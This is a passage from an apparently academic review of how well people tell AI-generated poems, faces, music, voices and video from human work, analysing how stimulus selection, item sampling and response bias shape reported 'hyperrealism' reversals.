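The optimised profiles of Jakesch and colleagues suggest that a realistic value for ρ is about .26. The top 20% of a bell curve averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, and readers' impressions of the chosen profiles moved by about 0.36 standard deviations (0.36/1.40 ≈ .26). However, a classifier chose those profiles, and a person might do better or worse.

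### Poems picked by hand and at random

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, tested the effect of selection directly. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professional poets, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it write several continuations of each. One group of readers saw the AI poem that the two researchers agreed was the best of each batch, while the other group saw one drawn from the same batch at random. Each of the 185 readers saw ten pairs of poems, one human and one AI, with the same opening, and could earn €0.50 for identifying the origin correctly.

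Readers were right 65.5% of the time with the random poems and 53.7% with the hand-picked ones. The formula for paired tests gives d′ values of 0.56 and 0.13, respectively. Selection lowered d′ by about 0.43, which implies a ρ of .28 if the researchers chose from ten poems or .37 if they chose from five.

Picking the best of GPT-2's poems brought readers close to chance but did not produce a reversal, because its ordinary poems were so easy to spot. The same amount of selection would have lowered accuracy in pairs to about 38% for a generator whose ordinary poems had a d′ of zero.

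The researchers picked the poems they thought best, not the ones they thought most human. A separate group of readers preferred the AI poem to the human one 33% of the time when the AI poem was chosen at random and 38% when it was hand-picked. This 5-point rise is smaller than the 12-point drop in detection, so selection probably did more than make the poems likeable. The researchers may have rejected poems with an incoherent line that would have shown they were AI-generated.

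In an earlier experiment in the same paper, readers correctly told GPT-2's poems from short poems by paid amateurs 50.2% of the time. The researchers had chosen the AI poems from GPT-2's output but had drawn the human poems at random from the acceptable entries. Without the later comparison, someone reading the paper might overlook this selection and attribute the whole result to GPT-2's skill. Köbis and Mossink call the choice of outputs a new "researcher degree of freedom", a decision that can change a study's result. They suggest standard rules for selection, or letting other participants choose.

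### Faces selected on both sides

Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, screened the photographs as well as the AI faces. They began with 100 StyleGAN faces and 100 portraits from Flickr-Faces-HQ. Four people rated how real the AI faces looked, another four rated the photographs, and the researchers kept the 50 highest-rated of each.

In their first experiment, participants saw each face for three seconds and answered "real" or "fake". The average d′ was −0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.03), and participants leaned towards "real" (c = 0.36). Miller and colleagues argue that the preselection biased the study towards finding hyperrealism. Choosing realistic AI faces lowers d′, but choosing realistic photographs raises it. If later viewers had agreed equally well with both groups of raters, the two effects would have cancelled out,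 and only the tendency to answer "real" would have grown.

This can be checked against a later experiment, in which Tucciarelli and colleagues showed 116 new participants a random mixture of kept and discarded faces. The d′ was 0.05 for the kept faces, not significantly different from zero, and 0.30 for the discarded ones. (The paper gives the difference as 0.36, apparently repeating the figure for the criterion, but the two averages imply 0.25.) In a mixed model, being in the kept set also made AI faces seem more real by a larger factor than it did photographs, though this difference was only just significant (p = .045).

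A judge with the average d′ and c in each condition would call the faces real at these rates:

| Faces | Called real |
|---|---|
| Kept photographs | 65% |
| Discarded photographs | 56% |
| Kept AI faces | 63% |
| Discarded AI faces | 44% |

Selection raised both rates, but its effect on AI faces was about twice its effect on photographs (0.49 against 0.24 standard deviations). The average of the top half of a bell curve is 1.60 standard deviations above the average of the bottom half, so ρ was about .30 for the AI faces and .15 for the photographs. The raters may have agreed with later viewers more about AI faces because some of those faces had obvious flaws. Miller and colleagues are therefore right about the direction of the bias, but it was small. Over all 200 faces, d′ would have been about 0.17, and selecting both kinds of face lowered it by about 0.12.

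The original reversal also did not recur in another experiment, in which 232 people judged the same 100 preselected faces after seeing them in a different task. The average d′ was 0.15 among those who had known from the start that some faces were artificial and 0.05 among those who had not. Seeing the faces twice may have helped, but the preselected faces didn't produce a reversal in the mixed set either, where each face was new. The original d′ of −0.13 is small enough that differences between groups of participants may account for it.

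### Removing visible faults

Many researchers reject obviously defective AI items without ranking the rest. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) made more than 3,000 images of people with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. They kept 450 (about 15%) that were not identifiable as AI-generated at first glance.

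The team then compared these with uncurated images from the same prompts. Curation reduced people's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. If viewers keep the same threshold, a 19-point fall in hit rate requires a shift of at least 0.48 standard deviations, about as much as choosing one item from ten produces when ρ is .3.

The smaller effect for Midjourney suggests that curation matters less for some generators. Curation makes a difference only when some outputs look more human than others. If almost every output is convincing, rejecting the worst ones changes little.

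Researchers also edit samples before showing them to judges. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with machine learning expertise to evaluate research abstracts, some written by the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They first corrected typographical errors by hand, such as formulas the model had formatted inconsistently. This kept the test focused on the writing but removed a clue that might have helped readers recognise unedited AI output.

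Even when nobody tries to choose especially human-looking items, screening and repairs can remove useful cues and leave misleading ones. This can lower judges' accuracy from near chance to below chance.

### When the human items are unusual

Choosing human items that look less human than most human work lowers d′, just as choosing AI items that look more human than most AI work does. Difficult poems by famous poets can have this effect, and so can snapshots with odd lighting or heavy make-up.

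The faces that Tucciarelli and colleagues discarded show how much the choice of samples matters. Participants judged the kept and discarded faces in the same session, so we can calculate d′ for other combinations of the same pictures.

| | With the kept photographs | With the discarded photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Kept AI faces | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| Discarded AI faces | 0.54 | 0.30 |

The viewers, the generator and the source of the photographs are the same in all four cells. A researcher who paired the better AI faces with the worse photographs would have found a reversal, and one who did the opposite would have found that the viewers were fairly good at detecting AI.

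Researchers can skew a comparison by accident, without deliberately choosing the worst photographs. Davis makes this objection to Porter and Machery's choice of poets. ChatGPT's verse looked more human to non-experts than those poets' work did, but it might not look more human than greeting-card verse or song lyrics.

Matching the photographs to the AI faces, as Nightingale and Farid did, reduces this problem by preventing differences in features such as posture from helping or misleading viewers. But it doesn't make the photographs typical of the pictures people see online, because they are chosen to resemble the AI faces in those features.

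### Few items and many judgments

A set of items can also be unrepresentative by luck. Wells and Windschitl (1999) use the term "stimulus sampling" for testing several examples of a category, and say researchers need it whenever the examples may differ. One AI poem and one human poem could never show how people judge AI poetry, however many people read them. Ten poems of each kind would reduce this problem but not remove it.

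Suppose that AI and human items look equally human in general, but that the average impression of an item varies from one item to the next with a standard deviation of 0.5. Unbiased judges would then call about two-thirds of the items human between 28% and 72% of the time. With ten items of each kind, the variation between items alone gives d′ a standard error of

√(0.5²/10 + 0.5²/10) = 0.22.

About 5% of sets would have a d′ above 0.44 or below −0.44, even with an unlimited number of judges. If 1,000 people judged all 20 items, an analysis that treated their 20,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of only about 0.02. A d′ of −0.2 would then seem to be about ten standard errors from zero, when it was less than one. Adding judges makes the estimate more precise for those 20 items, but it takes more items to make the estimate a better guide to other items. With 100 items of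 each kind, the standard error from item variation falls to 0.07.

The usual remedy is a mixed model, which Porter and Machery used for their poems. In a simple version with random effects for both judges and items, the log-odds that judge j calls item i human are

a + b·AIᵢ + uⱼ + vᵢ.

AIᵢ is 1 for an AI item and 0 for a human one, so a positive b means AI items get more "human" answers. The random effects are uⱼ, the judge's leaning, and vᵢ, how human the item looks compared with others of its kind. If there are few items and they vary a lot, b will have a wide confidence interval.

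*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) shows that ignoring either source of variation can seriously bias an analysis, and recommends models of this kind. Wolsiefer makes a similar point about tests of implicit attitudes. If an analysis ignores variation between items, its conclusions apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same items, and a significant result may disappear with a comparable new set of items.

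However, a mixed model can't correct for selection, because it assumes that the items are a random sample from some population. If a researcher picked the best poem from every ten, the model estimates how people would judge other poems picked in the same way. It also can't show what would happen with another generator. For example, an experiment with 500 faces from StyleGAN2 still samples only one generator.

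New items provide a better check. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2014) argues that researchers who repeat an experiment should draw new items by the same standards they use to recruit new participants. Miller and colleagues reused Nightingale and Farid's faces, but Gray and colleagues and Kramer and colleagues found reversals with other faces, so the effect is not limited to one set of pictures.

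### Reversals that selection does not explain

Porter and Machery's poetry result is hard to attribute to selection of the AI poems, because they used the first five that ChatGPT wrote for each poet. If they had chosen the better of two poems instead, that could have produced the small d′ they found (−0.17), with a ρ of .3. The selection of human poems remains a possible cause.

For faces, the main evidence against this explanation is that faces of all races were screened in the same way, but the reversal appeared only for White faces. Screening might still have lowered d′ for all races, from slightly above zero to below zero for White faces and from well above zero to about zero for other faces.

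Screening alone could have produced the reversal only if the selection was strong. The average d′ for White faces in the reanalysis by Miller and colleagues was −0.59. If the correlation (ρ) between the screeners' judgments and later viewers' judgments was .3, the researchers would have had to keep only the best of about every 25 faces to lower the average that much. Rejecting defective faces is a much weaker form of selection. Even if later viewers had agreed perfectly with the screeners, removing the worst fifth of the faces would have lowered the average by only 0.35. Screening probably made the reversal larger, but it is unlikely to have caused all of it unless the researchers rejected a large share of the faces.

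### Which samples are representative

People who publish AI content also choose what to publish. The MIT Press Reader's *Can AI Write Authentic Poetry?* notes that computer poetry programs usually rely on people to pick good poems from a vast output. Köbis and Mossink mention a published interview with GPT-2 that drew criticism because *The Economist* had selected its most coherent and amusing replies. Miller and colleagues defend screening AI faces on the grounds that people who use them online also reject the ones with visible faults.

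Tucciarelli and colleagues studied only the most realistic faces because, they argue, advertisers and people who want to deceive others are likely to use them, and because newer generators will soon correct the flaws in the rest. The first reason supports selection in a study of deception. The second is more doubtful, because the best outputs of an old generator may not resemble the typical outputs of a new one. People selecting by hand choose the faces they find realistic, while a new generator may remove some flaws and introduce others.

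Whether researchers should use a filtered sample depends on what they are studying. They need random outputs to find out how human a generator's work usually looks. Random outputs are also appropriate for studying automated accounts and chatbots that send messages without anyone checking them first. A study of fake profiles should use the pictures that a careful deceiver would pick, perhaps from hundreds of candidates.

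Human items are often selected too. People choose their own profile pictures, and editors choose which poems to print. If the AI items are the best of ten and the human items are a random sample, a reversal may show only that selected work looks better than unselected work. Researchers can avoid this by applying the same selection rule to both kinds of item, or by including selected and random items of each kind and reporting how many candidates they started with. The difference between the selected and random AI items would then measure how much a deceiver gains from selection.

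## Whether the reversal appears in music, voices, video and newer images

Most of the reversals described so far came from still pictures of faces or short pieces of writing. In other media, such as music, speech and video, people mostly detect AI work at chance or better, with a few exceptions. If people generally found AI work more human than human work, the reversal should appear in these media too. The results fit better with the explanation that reversals depend on particular misleading cues, and so occur with some media, generators and items but not others.

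### Music

The most careful music experiment used songs that the researchers had neither made nor picked for quality. For *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) collected songs that people had made with Suno, a text-to-music service, and posted on Reddit. The human songs came from a 2019 collection of music by independent artists, which predates Suno. Each listener heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song. Two pairs were random, and two were matched, meaning that the songs shared a genre and software had rated them as sounding very alike. Fewer than 2.5% of possible pairs were similar enough to qualify as matched.

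Listeners could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither were AI-generated, or that they couldn't tell. In 57% of answers, they picked just one song as AI-generated. Those answers were right 53% of the time for random pairs and 66% for matched pairs, equivalent to d′ values of 0.11 and 0.58 under the formula for paired tests. With about 350 such answers for each type of pair, the 95% interval for random pairs is roughly 48% to 58%. Listeners therefore performed at chance, not below it, on random pairs and clearly above chance on matched pairs.

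It may seem odd that similar songs were easier to tell apart. But a listener comparing a metal song with a pop song hears many differences that have nothing to do with AI, and matching removes some of them. If the impressions of the two songs have a correlation of r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)), so

proportion correct = Φ(d′/√(2(1 − r))).

A higher r moves the score further from 50%, but only in the direction d′ already had. If listeners had found the AI songs more human, matching would have pushed their scores further below 50%. The 66% score is therefore good evidence against a reversal for those songs.

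Matching probably didn't produce the whole improvement. For a d′ of 0.11 to give a score of 66%, r would have to be about .97, which is hard to believe of any two songs. Even if the true score for random pairs was 58%, the top of its interval, r would have to be .76. The two conditions also used different songs, five of each kind in the random pairs and ten of each in the matched ones, so the matched AI songs may have been easier to spot. Figueiredo and colleagues describe the effect of matching as causal because they assigned pairs to listeners at random, but they did not assign songs to conditions at random. In their mixed model, which allows for differences in difficulty between pairs, the effect was not significant at the .05 level (p = .10).

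The listeners were also more attentive than average. The team kept 308 of the 653 people who logged in, dropping anyone who already knew one of the songs or who failed to recognise the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a final check.

A second experiment did find a very large reversal, but only for one pair of pieces. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026), in *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, tested 152 people in September 2024 with four one-minute instrumentals, two calm and two upbeat. For each mood, Suno made one piece and a producer at Myndstream, a company that makes music for relaxation, composed the other from the same written brief. The researchers used Suno's output from a single round of generation rather than picking the most human-sounding of many attempts.

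A third of the participants heard the music without labels and judged which pieces were human and which were AI. For the calm pair, 76.5% called Suno's piece human and 80.4% called the human piece AI. Only 13.7% labelled both correctly. The first two rates give a d′ of about −1.6, almost twice the size of the reversal for GPT-4.5 with a persona. But for the upbeat pair, 56.9% of the same people were right.

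A single pair of pieces can't show how people judge Suno's music in general. If pieces of music vary as much as the items in the earlier stimulus-sampling example, the choice of pieces alone gives d′ a standard error of about 0.7. The human calm piece may also have been unusually easy to mistake for AI, because the producer used digital instruments and the brief asked for ambient synthesisers and "ethereal effects".

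The same experiment helps show whether liking a piece leads people to believe a human made it, or the reverse, because the researchers randomly gave some participants true labels and others false ones. When Suno's calm piece was labelled as AI, 41% of participants preferred it to the human piece. When it was labelled as human, 72% did, close to the 69% among participants given no labels. Across both pairs, the odds of preferring the AI piece were three times as high with false labels. So believing that a human made something can increase how much people like it, and a correlation between the two can't be entirely due to liking leading to belief.

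Of three further studies, two are weaker evidence of a reversal than they first appear, and the third points the other way. *Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) reports that 56.6% of participants found a machine's piece more human-like than real Beethoven, but the test again used only one pair of pieces, and 20 highly trained musicians split evenly, with nine choosing each piece and two unsure. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, conservatory-trained listeners misattributed most of the human-composed excerpts, but the study also included music by AI and by AI and humans together. If listeners chose among all three categories, guessing would misattribute two-thirds of the excerpts. In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, which used an older generator, OpenAI's Jukebox, the 32 respondents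 did fairly well, correctly identifying 70.3% of AI excerpts and 61.3% of human ones (d′ = 0.82).

The calm pair is the only clearly negative result among these music studies, and none of them shows a clear reversal across a broad set of pieces.

### Why 97% of listeners failed Deezer's test

The best-known figure about AI music comes from a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries that the streaming company Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling firm Ipsos. According to 6AM Group, a music website, participants heard three tracks and had to say whether they were fully AI-generated, and 97% failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three were rock, two by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

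Anyone with fewer than three right answers probably failed, which would make the test very hard to pass. If someone answers "AI" to a share q of tracks regardless of what they hear, the chance of getting two AI tracks and one human track right is q²(1 − q).

| Listener | Chance of failing |
|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on every track | 49% |
| Right 62.5% of the time on every track | 76% |
| No ability, answers "AI" half the time | 87.5% |
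| No ability, answers "AI" 36% of the time | 92% |
| No ability, answers "AI" 20% of the time | 97% |

The fourth row assumes a leaning towards "human" of the size found in several experiments (a c of about 0.35). Strict scoring and an ordinary leaning therefore account for most of the failures. Either a stronger leaning or unusually convincing AI tracks would account for the rest. A listener who got two tracks right would also have failed, so the 97% doesn't show that listeners did worse than chance, or even that they had no ability. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri nevertheless cite the survey as showing that 97% of people found AI music indistinguishable from human music.

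The Independent describes a different task, in which people had to pick the one human song out of three. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, so a 3% success rate would be a very large reversal. 6AM Group's wording makes this reading less likely, but the figure shouldn't be used as evidence of a reversal unless the scoring rule is known.

### Voices

Voice researchers have tested directly for hyperrealism and not found it. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) started with recordings of 40 English speakers and used ElevenLabs software to make two kinds of AI voice. Generic voices matched a speaker's gender and accent but didn't imitate anyone in particular. Clones imitated the individual speakers and were made from about four minutes of each person's speech. Each of the three experiments, all run in October 2024, had 50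 British listeners, who heard one sentence from each voice.

| AI voices | Other voices in the test | AI voices called human | Human voices called human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Human | 41% | 81% | 1.30 |
| Clones | Human | 58% | 62% | 0.10 |
| Generic | Human and clones | 39% | 72% | 0.86 |
| Clones | Human and generic | 70% | 72% | 0.13 |

The 0.86 follows from the two rates beside it. Lavan and colleagues give 2.93, which doesn't fit those rates.

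The second row is the closest voice equivalent of the face experiments. Its d′ has a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.22, so listeners were at chance or slightly above it. This rules out a reversal as large as those for faces, at least for this set of voices. In the mixed test, d′ for clones was small but significantly above zero. Listeners leaned towards "human" when judging clones (c was 0.29 in the first test and 0.65 in the mixed one), and this bias explains why they accepted most of the clones, even without a reversed cue.

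The researchers prepared their recordings in ways that favored hyperrealism. They regenerated any AI clips that had audible faults, as the face researchers had rejected defective pictures. They also edited out breaths and background noise from both human and AI recordings, which may have removed some signs of a real speaker. The results also give little support to the idea that AI output seems human because it is average. Generic voices seem more likely to sound average than clones, which copy the peculiarities of individuals, yet listeners found the generic voices much easier to detect.

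For some speakers, the clone did sound more real than the original recording, and a researcher who happened to choose only those speakers would have found a reversal. Listeners also called the same 40 real voices human 81% of the time when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the alternatives were clones. Convincing fakes apparently make people doubt real recordings, which raises the false-alarm rate.

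Listeners were better at detecting ElevenLabs clones in other experiments, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024). The 300 listeners heard clips of 220 American speakers and their clones. They recognised 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, for a d′ of 0.73 and a c of only 0.09, which is well above chance. These clones may have been cruder than those of Lavan and colleagues, because each was made from two short recordings rather than four minutes of audio. Barrington and colleagues also cleaned the real recordings less thoroughly.

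A different group of listeners, who did not know that any voices were artificial, heard pairs of clips and said whether the speaker was the same. They judged a clone and its original to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. A cloned voice can therefore pass as a particular person's even when many listeners would suspect AI if asked.

A forced-choice test gave a similar result. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* that Patti Adank of University College London and Han Wang of the University of Roehampton cloned the voices of ten British speakers. Listeners heard the same sentence from a person and from the clone, and picked the real speaker 70.4% of the time (d′ = 0.76). Hearing identical sentences may have helped, as matched songs seem to have in the music experiment.

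The clones were also easier to understand against background noise, where 80 participants correctly identified 67.5% of the clones' words and 54.1% of the human speakers'. Readers of poetry seem to have taken clear writing as a sign of a human author, but clearer speech did not make these clones pass as human, perhaps because the steadier pitch and loudness that may have made them clearer also sounded artificial.

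### Video

People also do better than chance with recent video generators. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 US adults clips of everyday scenes, such as cooking or melting glaciers. The AI clips came from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each participant judged nine AI and nine human-made clips, all silent, and never saw both versions of a topic. They were right about 62% of the time, with an average d′ of 0.66. They leaned towards neither answer (c = 0.02).

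The team screened the clips for realism, tested 58 candidates on 100 other people and used the results to choose the final 42, so the clips were not a random sample of what these generators produce. Choosing realistic AI clips should lower d′, but it was still clearly positive. There were few clips, but the result doesn't depend on a single pair, as the calm music result did.

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) found a similar average but large differences between types of clip. Participants judged 18 real videos and 18 AI ones, made with Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE, and were right 60% of the time. They did better on films and historical scenes than on natural environments, which they often mistook for AI, but that alone doesn't establish a reversal. Xue and colleagues cite 43% accuracy for clips made from text alone, in an experiment where overall accuracy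 was about 60%, but the 43% is only a hit rate, the share of those AI clips that people correctly identified as AI.

Face swaps, which put one person's face onto real footage of another, are easier still. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 100 people judged videos from an existing collection, mostly of people facing the camera, and another 100 judged phone recordings of everyday activities at home. Each person saw 60 videos from a pool of 1,000 and rated how likely each was to be fake. They were right 74.3% of the time on the first set and 78.4% on the second. Their AUCs of .82 and .85 correspond to d′ values of about 1.3 and 1.4.

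Most of the human errors were missed fakes, which suggests that people leaned towards answering "real" but did not show the reversal. The 95 automatic detectors in the comparison averaged only 61.0% and 53.7%, and their most common error was calling real videos fake. Because a face swap keeps most of the original footage, people may have been looking for a bad join between the face and the rest of the picture. Fully generated clips have no such join, so these scores are weak evidence about the detection of Sora or Veo clips.

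### AI teammates in a group chat

Interrogators often chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over a human, so a reversal might also be expected in conversation. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested a less artificial situation. They put 786 people into three-member text chats to rank survival items, discuss an ethical dilemma or write something creative. The researchers did not disclose that some teammates were AI agents. After the chats, participants said whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure.

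Participants labeled 31.7% of AI teammates and 27.6% of human teammates as AI. Those rates give a d′ of 0.12 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.26), so detection was at chance or slightly above it, and the interval almost rules out an overall reversal. In groups of two humans and one AI, d′ was 0.02 with argumentative agents and −0.07 with supportive ones. Those intervals are wider and reach down to about −0.4, so a modest reversal in such groups remains possible.

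People in Yan and colleagues' study leaned substantially towards answering "human". Their response rates give a c of 0.54 if "not sure" counts as not suspecting AI, and 0.38 without the unsure answers. This might be expected, since they had no reason to suspect their teammates during the chat. Yan and colleagues call the leaning slight because β, another measure of bias, was 1.065. But β equals e raised to the power c·d′, so when d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 however strongly people lean.

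The researchers also calculated a d′ for each participant and concluded from the average of about zero that nobody was much good at the task. But each person made only two judgments, and a d′ based on two answers is almost entirely noise, so the study could have missed a few people who were skilled at detection.

Participants rated human teammates as slightly more human than AI teammates, with averages of 5.40 and 5.10 on a seven-point scale. Some of that gap may come from the argumentative agents, which people trusted less. Participants tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly or wrote less conversationally, but the measured features of the chats explained only a small part of their answers. Software could classify the teammates very accurately from the conversations, so people missed useful cues. Like the readers of online profiles, they relied on cues that had little to do with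 whether the writer was human, but they did not, on balance, mistake signs of AI for signs of a human or the reverse.

### Why newer portraits gave the opposite result

Portraits provide the sharpest contrast with the StyleGAN experiments. When Kim and colleagues compared people with machine judges, the people correctly identified 85.7% of photographs and 84.7% of AI portraits, for a d′ of about 2.1. Ordinary viewers of StyleGAN3 faces had a d′ of about −0.5. For portraits, the average d′ fell from 2.33 among people in their twenties to 0.87 among those in their sixties, but no age group came near a reversal.

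Kim and colleagues suggest that people scored highly because the task was narrow and because they may have learned to recognise AI pictures as these became common. The narrow task might explain why their participants did better than people judging assorted fakes online, but not why they did better than people in the StyleGAN tests, which were just as narrow. The portraits were not trivially easy to judge, since the 19 AI models tested on them scored from 58% to 93%.

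The judges in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) were unusual. They volunteered through online communities and social media and received no money, only a score and a playful title at the end, so people who enjoyed spotting AI pictures were probably more likely to take part and to pass on the link. The practice portraits may have helped too, but five minutes of training raised d′ by only about 0.4 among ordinary viewers of StyleGAN3 faces, and the gap here is about 2.6. The judges' keenness may explain a good part of that gap, but probably not all of it.

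Kim and Kim's participants accepted 85.7% of the real photographs as real, while Gray and colleagues' untrained participants from Prolific accepted only about 54%, judging by their average d′ and c. The source of the photographs doesn't explain the difference, because Kim and Kim took theirs from Flickr-Faces-HQ, as did Gray and colleagues for the StyleGAN3 experiments. The voice experiments found the same kind of difference, in that real recordings seemed more real when the fakes around them were easy to spot.

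That leaves the AI portraits, which Kim and Kim made by giving each of 70 photographs to ChatGPT-4o and to Imagen 3, having each system write a prompt describing the picture, and using that prompt to generate a new portrait. The only later change they describe is a small white patch in the corner of every image, real or AI, to cover possible telltale marks. Among phone users, those who said they had looked at texture scored four percentage points higher than others, and those who said they had looked for a painting-like appearance scored about two points higher, with age, sex and other strategies held constant. These effects are modest, and people may not know what they relied on, but the results suggest that many of the AI portraits were recognizable from their surface appearance.

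Unlike Kim and Kim, Kramer and colleagues adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of their ChatGPT portraits, which gave a d′ of −0.50. These adjustments could have removed the features that helped Kim and Kim's participants. The two studies also used different photographs and judges, and possibly different versions of ChatGPT. Showing the same portraits to the same kind of judges with and without the adjustments would help show whether the adjustments explain the difference in results.

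The generator made some difference even within Kim and Kim's experiment, where phone users detected 88.3% of Imagen 3's portraits and 79.9% of ChatGPT-4o's, a difference of about 0.35 in d′. But two experiments with ChatGPT portraits produced such different d′ values that it is unsafe to attribute a reversal, or its absence, to the generator alone.

### How often results fall below chance

Ramos's review gives a rough count of below-chance results. Its only estimate clearly below 50% came from a study in which 565 US students and adults judged whether social media accounts belonged to bots or people. Ramos took two estimates from that study and summarises its finding as performance essentially at chance. Another study in the review, with 166 adults, reports that identification of AI faces fell below chance, and one with 37 children aged 6 to 10 describes their performance as at or below chance.

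The eight estimates clearly above 50% were all three of the review's voice estimates, three of its seven image estimates and two of its 24 text estimates. The entry for Lavan and colleagues must be based on their generic voices, because an accuracy of 52% for clones could not have an interval wholly above 50% with only 50 listeners. Small samples also partly explain the low share for text. Several text studies had fewer than ten judges, and an interval based on so few people will include 50% unless they are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

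Reversals are rare in this count, but it covers no music and could have missed small reversals. Two larger surveys that tested several media suggest that reversals are most likely with images. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), which had more than 3,000 participants, average accuracy was below 50% for images and no higher than 60% for any other medium. Half of the items were AI-generated, so the result for images implies a negative d′, though perhaps a very small one.

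In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, researchers imitated a social media feed and used AI items from publicly available tools. Their 1,276 participants were right 51.2% of the time.

| Type of item | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images | 49.4% |
| Silent video | 50.7% |
| Audio | 53.7% |
| Video with sound | 54.5% |

Across all media, participants recognised 64.6% of authentic items but only 38.8% of those with AI content. Together these rates give a d′ of 0.09 and a c of 0.33, which means that people could barely tell the items apart and leaned towards "real". That lean explains why the figure for AI content is far below chance. Sound helped a little, raising accuracy from 50.7% to 55.9% on 30 clips that the researchers showed both with and without it.

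Faces were the exception, at 46.6%, compared with 51.7% for animals and 54.7% for landscapes. If half of the faces were AI-generated, that implies a d′ of about −0.2. However, people with the same leaning and no ability to tell real faces from AI-generated ones would also score 46.6% if 63% of the faces were AI-generated. The figure is consistent with the reversals in the StyleGAN experiments but doesn't confirm them on its own.

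Most of the known reversals involve faces, but faces aren't always the hardest pictures to judge. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Microsoft researchers analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online quiz taken by more than 12,500 people. Participants were right 62% of the time overall, and did best on human portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes.

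## Whether experience, feedback or training corrects judges

Judges may take signs of AI for signs of human origin, and vice versa, for two reasons. They may hold mistaken beliefs about AI output, perhaps formed on older systems, such as the belief that AI portraits have deformed ears. Or AI items may look or sound more human to them, whatever they believe about AI. Correct information should quickly change a mistaken belief, but an impression may persist, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone measures them. Researchers can compare these explanations by training judges, or by finding judges who already do better and asking what they do differently.

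### Super-recognisers and unusually average faces

For *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 controls on 200 White faces, half of them AI-generated. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that the super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the controls 50.7%. The gap is about half the standard deviation between individuals, so some controls did better than some super-recognisers.

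The controls scored slightly above chance, while ordinary viewers in other StyleGAN experiments scored below it. But these controls were highly motivated and had above-average face-recognition skills. The super-recognisers beat a more typical sample by 15 percentage points, so that sample scored about 42%, close to the 43% in Miller and colleagues' Experiment 1. Motivation alone probably doesn't explain the controls' better score, because the unpaid database volunteers in Gray and colleagues' experiments did no better than people from Prolific. But those volunteers had ordinary face-recognition scores and judged faces from a newer generator.

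The super-recognisers seem to have done better partly because they treated unusual averageness as a sign of AI. The controls did not, and tended instead to assume that older-looking faces were real. Miller and colleagues' viewers did the opposite of the super-recognisers and took familiar, well-proportioned faces to be human.

In lens-model terms, averageness is an equally valid cue for everyone, but the groups use it differently. Super-recognisers treat it as a sign of "AI", controls ignore it, and typical viewers treat some of the qualities that go with it as signs of "human". This comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive because it combines two experiments that measured averageness differently. The scores fit this pattern well. Typical viewers scored about 42%, so reversing all their answers would have given them about 58%, roughly the same as the super-recognisers.

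In *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026), Dunn and Dawel argue that people still look for the faults that gave early AI faces away, such as distorted teeth or glasses that merge into the skin. Dawel adds that people who have played with ChatGPT or DALL·E may gain false confidence, because those tools make less realistic pictures than the best AI faces.

However, looking for faults that AI faces no longer have would not by itself push judges below chance. A judge who finds no faults in either kind of face will answer "human" to both, which gives a high criterion and a d′ of zero. For d′ to be negative, the photographs must seem to have more faults than the AI faces, which could happen if people mistake a crooked tooth or harsh lighting in a real photograph for a generator's error. Dunn and colleagues did not test this. The super-recognisers' success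 fits the perceptual explanation just as well, since nobody had told them that AI faces are unusually average.

### Teaching viewers which cues mislead them

A training programme called DISCERN-AI provides a more direct test, because it teaches people which cues they have been interpreting the wrong way round. Researchers at the University of Southampton based it on Miller and colleagues' results. The university's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a three-part session lasting 15 to 20 minutes. Trainees first learn that proportionate and familiar faces are more likely to be AI and memorable ones more likely to be real. They then learn about useful signs that people often overlook, such as a highly polished image. Finally, they learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help.

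The programme combines these instructions with practice. In the University of Southampton's plan for the project, trainees see a mix of AI and real faces, guess whether each one is real, and then see the right answer. Each block of practice focuses on one feature.

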